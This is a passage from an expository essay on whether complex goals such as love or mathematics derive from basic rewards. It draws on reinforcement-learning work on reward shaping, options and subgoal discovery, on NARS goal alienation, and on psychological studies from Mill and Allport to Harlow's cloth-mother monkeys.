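so the best policy is now to circle forever and never reach the goal. With a bonus below about 0.112, going to the goal would still have been better. The safe size depends on the length of the path and of the loop, however, and a designer or a brain may know neither in advance.

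Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that is safe at any size and traced some well-known failures of such bonuses to other forms. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F never changes which policies are best. Bahrpeyma (2026) sets out the theorem's converse in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If a bonus does not have this form, adding it makes the agent prefer a worse policy in at least one environment. The theorem covers tasks that go on forever and tasks that end, provided the final situation has a potential of 0.

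In the waypoint example, suppose the waypoint has a potential of 1/6 and every other situation has a potential of 0. Entering the waypoint still gives a reward of 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15, as before. But leaving it now gives a reward of −1/6, which is discounted to −0.15 because it comes one step later, so each visit adds nothing overall. Circling forever is worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth 0.478, just as if there were no bonus.

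The same thing happens on any path. If the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + ...

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same weight, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same intuition: every policy that starts from a given situation loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, the potential works like altitude. A walker who returns to her starting point has no net change in height, however much she climbed.

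Learned value already has this form. The prediction error contains γ times the value of the new situation minus the value of the old one, which is the bonus F with value as the potential. A monkey that gets a positive error when it hears a tone gets a correspondingly smaller error when the juice arrives, so it could not gain by arranging to get both errors. Without discounting, Juechems and Summerfield's measure of progress also has this form, with a potential that falls as distance from the setpoint grows. Someone who moved away from her goal and then back would regain only the reward she had lost.

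But such a bonus does not give the agent anything new to pursue. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given the bonus learns exactly as it would if it had started with different value estimates. The bonus works as a hint about where reward is likely to be. It can make learning much faster, but it does not change what the agent should do once it has learned the task.

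Researchers have extended the theorem to more elaborate subgoals. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds the potential from an ordered list of subgoals and the history of what the agent has visited, without changing the best policy. Some extensions have failed. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting arbitrary bonuses into a potential-based form that was later found to be capable of changing the best policy. The researchers who discovered this proposed reducing the bonus during training until it had no effect. That would suit a subgoal that helps early in training and then becomes unnecessary.

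*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully when they choose a goal, but are driven mainly by progress towards it once they are engaged. In the paper's model, progress triggers dopamine release even if the activity is worthless, as with an evening of solitaire. Lack of progress eventually prompts the person to reconsider. An active goal also has to be fairly close, perhaps a few days away at most, so a distant goal such as proving a theorem needs a succession of nearer ones. On this account, a subgoal's wider value affects what a person does when she selects it and again when she gets stuck, but only weakly in between. Much of the paper's initial support for this comes from everyday observation, though the paper also implements the idea in a computational model.

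### Subtasks that keep the original reward

Sutton and colleagues looked for subtasks that would give an agent something new to learn while still taking the main reward into account. In previous methods, the agent's subtask was often to reach a place as quickly as possible, regardless of any rewards or penalties along the way. In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent collects the ordinary reward until it stops. It then receives a stopping value, which is the estimated value of the place where it stopped plus a bonus if a chosen feature is high there. Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing.

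Their simplest test used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow hallway. The agent started in one room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Part of the first room had a penalty of 1 per step, and the discount factor was 0.99. The best route avoided the penalties and was worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. The hallway was a natural subgoal because every route went through it. An option that took the shortest path to the hallway crossed the penalized area, while the reward-respecting option went around it.

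Sutton and colleagues then had the agent plan with each option. It found a good plan much faster with the reward-respecting option. With the shortest-path option, planning was slower than with no options at all, either because the agent had one more possibility to consider at every step or because the option was rarely part of a good route. Both options had the hallway as their subgoal, but only the reward-respecting option took into account other rewards on the way there.

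The size of the bonus also mattered. When Sutton and colleagues raised the weight on reaching the hallway from 1 to 100, the reward-respecting option took the shortest path and went through the penalties. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe route takes 12 steps and a direct route takes eight, with penalties on steps three to five that total about 2.91 after discounting. If the hallway is worth 1, the safe route earns 0.895 and the direct route earns 0.932 − 2.91, or about −1.98. If the hallway is worth 100, the safe route earns 89.5 and the direct route earns about 90.3. The agent still counts every penalty, but reaching the hallway four steps sooner now adds about 3.7, which outweighs them.

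A larger test had four rooms, four hallway subtasks and an agent that often slipped in the wrong direction. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, then shortest-path options, then eigenoptions (which come from the layout of the environment), and then the option-critic's options. An agent with only basic actions started slowly but eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than the others. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final difference may not be significant.

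These experiments were small, and Sutton and colleagues did some of the subgoaling themselves by picking the hallways as features and running the learning and planning steps one after another. But the experiments illustrate a tension in the proposal. Ng and colleagues' bonus is perfectly faithful to the original reward but gives the agent no new goal. A subtask with its own aim can be more useful because the agent learns a skill it may need later, but something has to keep the subtask's bonus in proportion. If complex goals are subgoals of this kind, the dependence claim holds only as long as the bonus is kept in proportion.

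### Agents that set their own subproblems

In Sutton's OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture, the agent would choose its own features. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk Sutton gave that year, describes a five-step cycle in which the agent constructs a new feature, sets itself the subtask of achieving it, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model. The agent can then build further features from those it already has, which is supposed to lead to increasingly abstract skills. Every part of the system keeps learning throughout the agent's life.

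Of the designs considered here, OaK comes closest to a working version of the reply. A single reward signal defines success, and the agent generates everything else from experience. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton, speaking at MIT, showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to another. He described the baby as setting itself problems, such as getting a toy to make its sound again, and said, "In no way are all possible sub-problems built in."

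He also acknowledged that he could not yet show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because researchers still lack reliable methods for continual learning. Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget earlier skills or gradually lose the ability to acquire new ones. The agent also needs a way to generate new features from old ones. Without that, OaK cannot explain how a child who enjoys a noisy toy could develop the concept of an interesting theorem.

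Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, demonstrate parts of such a system with Wayfarer, an agent that finds its own options while learning to play video games from the images on the screen. Wayfarer learns features that change slowly as it moves about, and concentrates on aspects of the screen that its own actions affect. In a game with two areas joined by a narrow passage, such a feature might be low in one area and high in the other, because the agent seldom crosses. Wayfarer then learns two options for each feature, one that raises it and one that lowers it. A separate network learns from the game's score when to use each option.

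Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that have been especially hard for learning agents. Its median score was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. It beat two comparable agents and roughly matched DreamerV3, which plays several copies of a game at once and learns from imagined experience. In shorter runs, Wayfarer's median score was about 2.5 times that of a version without options, but its mean was only about 20 per cent higher. In *Private Eye*, a single option learned to take a detective to a gun about 600 correct decisions away. In *Pitfall!*, options learned to cross a deadly puddle and leap over holes, but neither Wayfarer nor the other agents scored above zero.

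Wayfarer learns its options without using the score. An option that heads for a distant part of the game exists before the agent has any reason to expect reward from going there, and reward only determines whether the agent uses it. The aims of these options therefore did not begin as subgoals. A defender of the origin claim could reply that an aim becomes the agent's goal only when the agent selects it for the sake of reward. This is a fair description of Wayfarer, but it narrows the claim, because reward then selects among aims that some other process created.

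Wayfarer also seems to rely on its options less as it gains experience. In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it strongly preferred options shortly after discovering a room and later relied more on basic actions. Options from the first room also worked in rooms the agent had never seen, where it used them to climb ropes and avoid skulls. Lintunen and Machado call such examples anecdotal. The agent does not yet plan with its options.

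*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, which sets subgoals when it gets stuck, much as Soar does. AgentOWL receives a target goal from outside and tries to learn an option that achieves it. If it has practised all its relevant options enough to judge them and none succeeds often enough, it generates a new subgoal. It then adds a corresponding option to its collection and a hypothetical model of that option to its world model.

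Explicit derivation has also returned in agents based on language models. In *LAGO* (2026), one such agent splits a user's task into subtasks and gives each to an existing helper or a new one. Each helper has a description of its goal, a policy, a stopping condition and a verifier that checks the result. Such a system can work with subgoals that no Atari agent could represent. But the language model learned its concepts from human writing, and the system starts from a user's request, so it doesn't show how an agent could form such concepts from basic rewards on its own. Checking the result also requires enough understanding of the subtask to judge it, which an innate evaluator of proofs could not have.

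No one seems to have combined all of these abilities. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten desirable properties of an agent that learns throughout its life. These include acquiring skills before any reward makes them useful and building plans out of reusable smaller plans. Existing methods may have one or more of these properties, but Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten. The reply therefore has several workable mechanisms for simple subgoals but no demonstration that any of them leads from bodily rewards to goals like the mathematician's.

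### What each mechanism assumes

*Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (Corbacho, 2019) defines an agent that has built-in drives and builds new structures, including goals, as it meets new problems. The definition requires six components: the drives, a set of schemas (units of perception, prediction or action), the connections between them, a network that records their support, the cause-and-effect relations the agent has learned, and an algorithm that builds new schemas. Other mechanisms need less, but all add something to Legg and Hutter's agent, which is only a rule for choosing actions.

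| Mechanism | What the architecture must contain | What connects the subgoal to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end analysis | Explicit goals, operators with known effects, a table linking differences to operators | Nothing, unless the starting goal stands for a reward |
| Impasses in Soar | Rules, a way to detect impasses, the ability to suspend a task | Nothing directly; the subgoal ends with the impasse |
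| Goal refinement in CogPrime | Explicit goals, probable links between contexts, procedures and goals | The top-level goal and the accuracy of the links |
| Temporal-difference learning | A reward signal, stored values, features that tell situations apart | Prediction errors, which change the values when rewards change |
| Options | Policies that run as units, stopping conditions, a source of subtasks | Nothing in the option itself; it depends on the subtask |
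| Potential-based bonus | A potential for every situation | The best policies stay the same, but the agent gains no new goal |
| Reward-respecting subtasks | Features, options, models of options, a planner | The original reward still counts, unless the bonus is too large |
| Wayfarer | Features learned from experience, separate networks for skills and for the main task | Reward decides which options the agent uses, but does not create them |
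| OaK | All that reward-respecting subtasks need, plus feature construction and reliable continual learning | The main reward, if the agent keeps its subproblems useful for planning |

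## Subgoals that outlive the goals they served

Long before anyone built a learning agent, writers on human motives noticed goals that seem to contradict the dependence claim because they last after they stop serving anything more basic. A familiar example is the miser's love of money.

### Money, virtue and habit

John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people desire as an end. Money looks like a counterexample because people may come to want it for itself. Mill says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people first want it only for what it buys, but may come to want it for itself because they associate it with so many satisfactions. The desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desire for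 what it would buy fades. Mill gives a similar account of virtue, which he thinks people first value because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain.

The miser's fading appetites are a natural test of the dependence claim. He values what money can buy much less than he used to, yet he pursues money harder than before. Mill saves his own thesis by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness, since having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy.

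G. E. Moore ridiculed this move in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He objects that coins are not in the miser's mind, so they can't be part of the miser's pleasant feelings. Moore thinks Mill counts a mere means as part of the end, and so destroys the distinction between means and ends on which Mill's theory rests. On a more charitable reading, Mill means that the pleasure of owning money is part of happiness. But if the miser wants the coins for that pleasure, they are again a means. If he wants the coins themselves and the pleasure merely follows, then pleasure is not the only thing he wants. The content claim faces the same difficulty, with reward in place of pleasure.

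Mill also concedes that people with fixed purposes may carry them out without thinking of any pleasure, even when the pains outweigh it. He says the will starts as "the child of desire" but later comes under the control of habit, so people sometimes desire a thing only because they will it. He therefore describes two ways people can come to pursue a means independently of its original end. They can come to find it attractive in itself, or they can keep pursuing it out of habit after the attraction has gone.

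### Functional autonomy

The psychologist Gordon Allport turned such cases into a general principle. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued against theories, such as those of Freud and William McDougall, that trace every adult interest to a few instincts shared by everyone. He accepted that all adult purposes have origins in infancy, but thought that the tie breaks as a person matures: "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional." He therefore accepted something close to the origin claim but rejected the dependence claim. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote his 1961 definition, which counts an acquired motive as autonomous if its tensions differ in kind from those it developed from.

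Many of his examples come from everyday life. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still craves the sea. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though careful work now loses him money. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law and the neighbours, but she stays devoted to him when he has grown into a criminal who drains her savings.

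Learned value could explain the sailor's craving without a new kind of motive. In temporal-difference learning, the sea loses value only when he goes there and doesn't get the reward he expected. As a banker, he stays ashore, so his craving may reflect an estimate he has had no chance to correct. The craftsman and the mother are harder to explain this way because they find out every day that the old rewards are gone. But the craftsman may still enjoy other people's respect, and looking after a child may trigger an innate attachment, in which case the mother's devotion would be a basic goal rather than a subgoal that outlived the goal it served.

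Allport also cites experiments. W. C. Olson put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears twice, four days apart. The rats began cleaning their ears more than untreated rats did. A month after the start, Olson could find no trace of irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. In another study, rats kept to a long and difficult path for a time after learning a short, easy one. Factory workers who had sped up for special incentives stayed at the faster pace after the incentives ended. These results show persistence, but a slowly fading habit would also produce them, and Allport admits that Olson's study does not establish whether the habit was permanent.

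A more basic objection is that functional autonomy names a change without explaining it. Calling the craftsman's standards autonomous means that they persist without the motive that produced them, but this persistence is what needed explaining. McDougall had already raised a related problem for Robert Woodworth's similar principle that mechanisms can become drives. If practice turns a means into a motive, well-practised skills such as walking and dressing should be among the strongest motives, but people mostly walk and dress for the sake of something else.

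Allport answers that only unfinished skills and projects supply their own motivation. Someone learning to drive a car is eager to do it, but the eagerness goes once driving has become automatic. Art, science and love are never complete, so interest in them can last a lifetime. In support, he cites experiments in which people interrupted during a task went back to it despite considerable opposition.

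This at least predicts which means will become ends, and mathematics is a likely example. But it rules out some of Allport's best evidence, because ear-cleaning and a faster pace of work are settled habits rather than skills still being learned. It also doesn't explain why people abandon so many unfinished projects without regret.

### How NARS makes and releases goals

Pei Wang has an explanation that depends on the limits of the mind concerned. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) program, meant to reason about any kind of problem. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, describe it as designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. All its beliefs are open to revision, and it never has time to consider everything it knows.

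In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang divides goals into original ones, which users give to his system, NARS, and derived ones, which the system produces itself. He treats the innate drives of people and animals as original goals and all their other motives as derived. If NARS has goal A and believes that achieving B would help to achieve A, it can derive B. It uses the derivation to adjust B's desire-value, which sums up how desirable B seems given all the goals considered so far. It does not act on B straight away, because another goal may call for the opposite.

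Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, give the rule for turning a desire into an active goal. A desire-value has two parts, a frequency f, which measures how far the evidence favours B, and a confidence c, which measures how much evidence there is. NARS combines them into an expected desirability

d = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

and pursues B if d exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.75 and a single derivation gives B a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.3. Then d is 0.65, and B remains a latent desire. If further goals and beliefs also favour B and raise the confidence to 0.6, d rises to 0.8 and NARS starts to pursue B. By this time, several goals may have contributed to the number, which does not show how much came from each.

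From then on, NARS treats B like any other goal. B competes with the rest for processing time and can stay active after the system has achieved, abandoned or forgotten A. Wang contrasts this with a subroutine in an ordinary program, which runs only as part of the routine that called it.

*Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) argues that a system with limited resources can't take all its goals into account in each decision or keep a complete record of how it derived them. This is one reason a subgoal can outlive the goal it served. A better memory would not solve the problem, because the status of the original goal doesn't settle whether the subgoal is still worth pursuing. Suppose a woman learns French for a job in Paris and the offer falls through. If she drops French immediately, she may regret it when a Canadian firm advertises a post the next year. The original goal may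 also be only temporarily inactive, and the subgoal may by now be serving other goals.

Besides, the belief that linked B to A came from experience and may be false. Achieving B might do nothing for A, or even make A impossible. So a means can become an end that has little to do with the original goal, which Wang calls goal alienation. He regards Allport's functional autonomy as the start of this process.

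### Whether alienation is inevitable

Wang concludes that "goal alienation is an inevitable process in any truly intelligent system". The only alternative he discusses is a system that derives only goals it can prove consistent with its original ones. He thinks such a system would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer, which does just what its users literally ask.

On a modest reading, he is very likely right. Suppose a mind derives 1,000 goals in its lifetime and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of outliving its purpose. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996 per cent. No mind with limited knowledge could expect to avoid every such mistake. But a reward-based account needs only a rough form of the dependence claim, which could still hold if a few goals outlived their purpose. Alienation would refute that form only if it were common among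 lasting and important goals like the mathematician's, and scarce resources alone don't guarantee that.

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the same limits and reaches a more moderate conclusion. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people form intentions partly because they can't deliberate afresh at every moment. Someone who has decided to take the morning train can buy a ticket and arrange a meeting on the assumption that she will be on it. Reconsidering every few minutes would take up time and make it harder to coordinate with others. She should therefore have a settled tendency not to reconsider unless she notices a serious problem, such as the cancellation of the meeting. For Bratman, the reason to pursue a means still depends on its end, though the agent doesn't keep checking whether the means serves that end.

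A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that a person works on a subgoal for eight hours a day, and on any day there is a 0.001 chance that it stops being useful. Checking whether it still is takes an hour. If she checks every n days, the checks cost 1/n hours a day. A lapse wastes about n/2 days before she discovers it, so the average waste is about 0.001 × 8 × n/2, or 0.004n hours a day. The total is

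1/n + 0.004n

which is smallest when n is about 16. Checking every 16 days costs about 0.13 hours a day, against just over an hour for daily checks. If she never checks, she eventually wastes eight hours every day. Limited resources are a good reason to check rarely, but in this example they are not a reason to stop checking. Wang could answer that a check often can't reveal whether a goal is still useful. That makes checks less valuable, and the best interval longer, but agents usually find out something about their own affairs.

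NARS is less extreme than the word "alienation" suggests. Hahm and colleagues mention in a note that the system keeps a limited record of a derived goal's origins. It also constantly removes low-priority goals, and a goal usually has to be derived many times before it becomes active. A derived goal that nothing else supports may therefore fade or never become active. Because NARS treats goals independently, a derived goal can outlive its parent, but it won't necessarily do so.

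The phrase "truly intelligent" is also a problem, because definitions of intelligence differ. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a system that had enough of both to check every derivation would not count as intelligent, however well it performed. Legg and Hutter's measure would still give such a system a high score. AIXI, their ideal agent, has no subgoals that could become detached from the goals they served.

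In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) treats goal stability as something to design for and proposes metagoals, which are goals about the system's own goals. Some metagoals aim to keep key properties of the goal system constant while the system changes itself, and others let goals change at a controlled pace. These proposals show that there is a good deal of middle ground between Wang's two options, strict proof and independent goals, though they do not prove that a limited system can avoid alienation.

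### What happens when the reward loses its value

Psychologists have tested more directly whether learned behaviour depends on its reward, by making the reward worthless. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave rats one kind of food pellet for pressing a lever and another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats next had the lever, it delivered nothing, so they could not learn anything new about the pellets by pressing it. Rats averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free ones. Since all the rats had been ill, general sickness can't explain the difference. They had apparently been pressing to get that particular food.

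Training can weaken this connection. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, compared rats trained with 100 pellet-rewarded presses and rats trained with 500. A later aversion to the pellets reduced pressing in the first group but had no clear effect in the second, whose rats kept pressing for food they would not eat.

So the first result favours dependence and the second counts against it, at least as a claim about behaviour. But the usual explanation of the overtrained rats is that they have stopped representing any outcome, so the sight of the lever triggers the press and the pressing no longer has a goal. This is the second of Mill's two processes, in which habit takes over from desire. To show that pressing had become a goal in its own right, an experimenter would have to block the rats' path to the lever and see whether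 they found another. Allport's craftsman passes a test of this kind, since he looks for new tools and materials when the old ones won't do.

Habits of this sort have proved hard to produce in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that volunteers who had pressed buttons for snacks on three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while volunteers with one day of training pressed less. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to the value of an outcome. Two experiments repeated Tricomi's, two had people act to avoid something unpleasant, and one rewarded correct responses. Extra training did not produce stronger habits in any of the five.

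These failures are only weak evidence for dependence. A few days of pressing buttons for small rewards is a poor model of a career in mathematics, and volunteers who know they are in an experiment may pay unusually close attention to which outcomes are still worth having. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that repetition alone makes human goals autonomous. If the mathematician's goal has outlived her father's praise, repeated practice is probably not the whole reason.

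Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that a change of bodily state can change how attractive a learned cue is without further learning. Whenever one lever appeared, rats received a squirt of intensely salty solution in the mouth; a different lever signalled sugar. The rats disliked the salt and learned to shrink from its lever. The experimenters then used drugs to induce a state of salt deprivation that the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats eagerly approached and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state and had always found the solution unpleasant.

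A simple stored-value account can't explain this result, because the lever had acquired a negative value and no rewarding experience had since raised it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the cue's attraction when the animal meets it again, combining what the cue predicts with the body's current need. The result therefore supports dependence but counts against temporal-difference learning as a full account of how dependence works. However, it concerns rats' innate appetite for salt and a cue they only had to perceive, and no known bodily state would make theorems attractive this abruptly.

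### When a different reward works better

Independence from the original goal may even help a limited agent. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the measure by which a designer judges an agent from the internal reward that the agent learns from. In the case of animals, evolution takes the designer's place and the measure is reproductive fitness. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward r that gives the best expected score:

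r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history produced when the agent learns from r, F is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over chance events. The best internal reward might seem to be F itself.

In one simulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and after it drank, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The designer's measure of success counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry. The researchers tested many possible internal rewards. The best ones depended on thirst as well as hunger, and agents that learned from them scored higher than agents whose reward copied the designer's measure.

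A smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose water is two steps from the food, eating and drinking take one step each, and every meal makes the agent thirsty. After each meal, it must walk to the water, drink, walk back and eat again, which takes six steps. An agent that plans only three steps ahead and gets reward only for meals can't foresee any reward after it eats. If it stays put when all its options look equal, it never eats again. Now add an internal reward of 0.5 for quenching thirst. The agent foresees this reward three steps ahead and goes to drink, and from the water it can foresee the next meal. If it always takes rewards as soon as it can, it eats 100 meals in 600 steps. An agent that plans six steps ahead gets its 100 meals without the extra reward.

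*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) draws the general conclusion that a well-chosen internal reward can make up for an agent's limits, such as shallow planning, while an agent without such limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's measure. This is compatible with Ng and colleagues' theorem on potential-based bonuses, which concerns the policies that are best by the original reward, not those a short-sighted agent will find.

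For the agent in the example, quenching thirst is rewarding in itself, and is a means to eating only from the designer's point of view. If the designer changed the world so that the agent could eat while thirsty, the agent would still have a reason to visit the water. But the designer built in that reward, so the agent never derived the goal from hunger in the first place. The optimal reward problem is therefore only indirect evidence against dependence. It explains why natural selection might favour animals that value useful things for themselves, and why evolution need not have tied each of an animal's goals to food or safety. It does not show that goals an agent forms during its lifetime become independent.

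### A history in reward

A defender of the subgoal proposal can accept that some goals become autonomous but reply that they still began as ways to get reward. Allport would agree, and *A General Theory of Intelligence* grants that an alienated goal "still comes from a parent goal and a parent belief". The student who took up mathematics to please her father, and carries on when praise no longer matters to her, would not have become a mathematician without that early reward.

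This reply defends the origin claim but not the dependence claim or the content claim. She may have acquired her goal through reward but no longer depend on that reward or aim at it, like the agent that kept visiting the library after the free meals ended.

The defender might add that finishing a proof still produces a reward signal in her brain, so she is still pursuing reward. If the signal persists only because her brain has not yet registered the loss of the old rewards, the proposal predicts that her interest will fade as the loss registers. If the signal no longer depends on praise, food or comfort, proving theorems has become rewarding in itself and is no longer a subgoal of anything more basic.

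## Human goals that did not begin as means

The miser, the craftsman and the student who studied to please her father all began by wanting one thing for the sake of another, so none of them counts against the origin claim. Love and theorems, the examples in Goertzel's complaint, are a harder test of that claim. In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists thought they could explain even an infant's love for its mother as something it learned from being fed.

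### Love learned from milk

Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, describes a view common among psychologists and sociologists that love derives from primary drives like those in Hull's theory, mainly hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex. John Dollard and Neal Miller applied this view to infants in *Personality and Psychotherapy* (1950). A hungry baby is uncomfortable until its mother arrives with milk, so it sees, hears and smells her every time the discomfort ends. A baby that feeds six times a day has had this experience more than 1,000 times by six months. The mother's presence therefore becomes rewarding, as the tone did for the monkey that learned to expect juice, and the baby starts to want her between meals too.

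Miller had already shown that animals can acquire a motive by association. In an experiment he published in 1948, he gave rats electric shocks in a white compartment, from which they could escape into a black one. He then turned off the shocks and closed the door, which the rats could open only by turning a small wheel. They learned to turn the wheel even though they were no longer being shocked. A baby might learn to love a face and cry to get it back in the same way that the rats learned to fear the white compartment and work to get out of it.

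Harlow accepted that a mother could become rewarding through food but doubted that this explained love. In the laboratory, things an animal associates with food lose their appeal fairly quickly once the food stops. But children keep loving their mothers long after they can feed themselves, and they also come to love other people.

### Cloth and wire mothers

To separate the effects of food and physical contact, Harlow gave eight newborn rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers each. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. The other was bare wire mesh, which could support an infant and hold a bottle just as well. He warmed both. Four of the infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother, and a device recorded how long each infant spent on each mother over 165 days.

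By the usual figures, given in Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment*, infants in both groups often spent 17 or 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and little more than an hour on the wire one. Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) reports that the infants fed by the wire mother stayed with her only as long as feeding required. They also became less responsive to her as they grew older. If infants loved a mother because she fed them, each feed should have made the wire mother more attractive. The two groups drank the same amount and gained weight at the same rate, so a difference in hunger can't explain the result.

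The infants also sought comfort from the cloth mother. When Harlow frightened them with a toy bear that marched forward beating a drum, they ran to her regardless of which mother had fed them. After clinging for a while, some went over to inspect the bear. In an unfamiliar room, the infants explored when she was there, returning to her now and then, but many froze, rocked or screamed when she was absent.

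Fear does not seem to explain the infants' attachment to the cloth mother any better than hunger does. Miller's rats show that learned fear can be a powerful motive, and Harlow himself compares the persistence of the infants' affection to that of learned fears. A defender of learned drives might therefore argue that the infants loved the cloth mother because she calmed them. But this doesn't explain why cloth was calming. Infants that Harlow raised with only a wire mother got no comfort from her, although she had provided all their milk. The calming effect seems to have come from soft contact, which was not on the list of bodily needs.

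Four of Harlow's infant monkeys grew up without any artificial mother. When they were 250 days old, he put a cloth mother and a wire mother in their cages, and they screamed and kept as far away as they could. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. So the monkeys apparently had an innate liking for soft contact but had to learn which object could provide it.

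Warmth might account for some of this liking, which would bring love closer to an ordinary bodily need. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes an observation from Harlow's laboratory in which an infant used to a warm artificial mother became much less affectionate and explored less when the experimenters replaced her with a cold one. Its affection returned when they brought the warm mother back. This observation involved only one monkey, and others point the other way. Heating a cloth mother did not seem to make her more attractive, and infants readily left a heating pad for an unheated cloth mother. Harlow cautions that his laboratory was always comfortably warm and that a cold one might have given different results.

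Nobody could ethically repeat the experiment with children, but conditions in some institutions came close. *What makes people grow?* describes how the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared infants in a foundling home with infants whose mothers looked after them in a prison nursery. Both places provided acceptable food, housing and medical care. In the foundling home, a single nurse looked after the infants, who lay in their cribs without human contact for most of the day. By about three, these children had the average height and weight of children half their age. Spitz did not assign infants to the two institutions at random, and the foundling home offered less stimulation of every kind, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of love. Still, it makes it hard to believe that company matters to a child only because it brings food.

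Harlow's results are strong evidence that an infant's attachment does not begin as a means to getting milk. They are weaker evidence against the origin claim itself, because a defender can add soft contact to the basic goals and derive adult love from that. Harlow also thought that the many forms of adult affection develop from the first attachment through learning, but he said little was known about how. His experiments with infant monkeys and terry-cloth mothers do not show how a woman comes to want true love and to have her own idea of what it would be.

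### Puzzles and windows

Research on monkeys also challenges the idea that all complex goals begin as means to basic rewards. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harry Harlow, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer reported that rhesus monkeys learned to take apart mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. Adding food to the puzzles made their performance worse. The researchers concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, and that it might be as fundamental as hunger.

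Robert Butler, at the same laboratory, put monkeys in a dimly lit box with a window that they could open by pressing a lever. The monkeys pressed it for hours just to look out, and more often to see another monkey than to see a bowl of fruit. Harlow's group later found the same curiosity in monkeys only three days old. These infants could barely walk, but they crawled across the box to the lever, and some pressed it hundreds of times within a few hours. Like the newborn children whose curiosity was hard to explain with Hull's theory, they had hardly had time to connect exploring with food.

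Robert White brought such findings together in *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959). Some theorists had tried to trace exploration indirectly to bodily drives, arguing that animals learn to explore because it leads to food or because it reduces their anxiety about unfamiliar things. White objected that animals explore most freely when they are well fed and safe, and that they keep exploring when no food follows. Anxiety also doesn't easily explain why curious animals look for novelty, since frightened animals usually avoid what frightens them.

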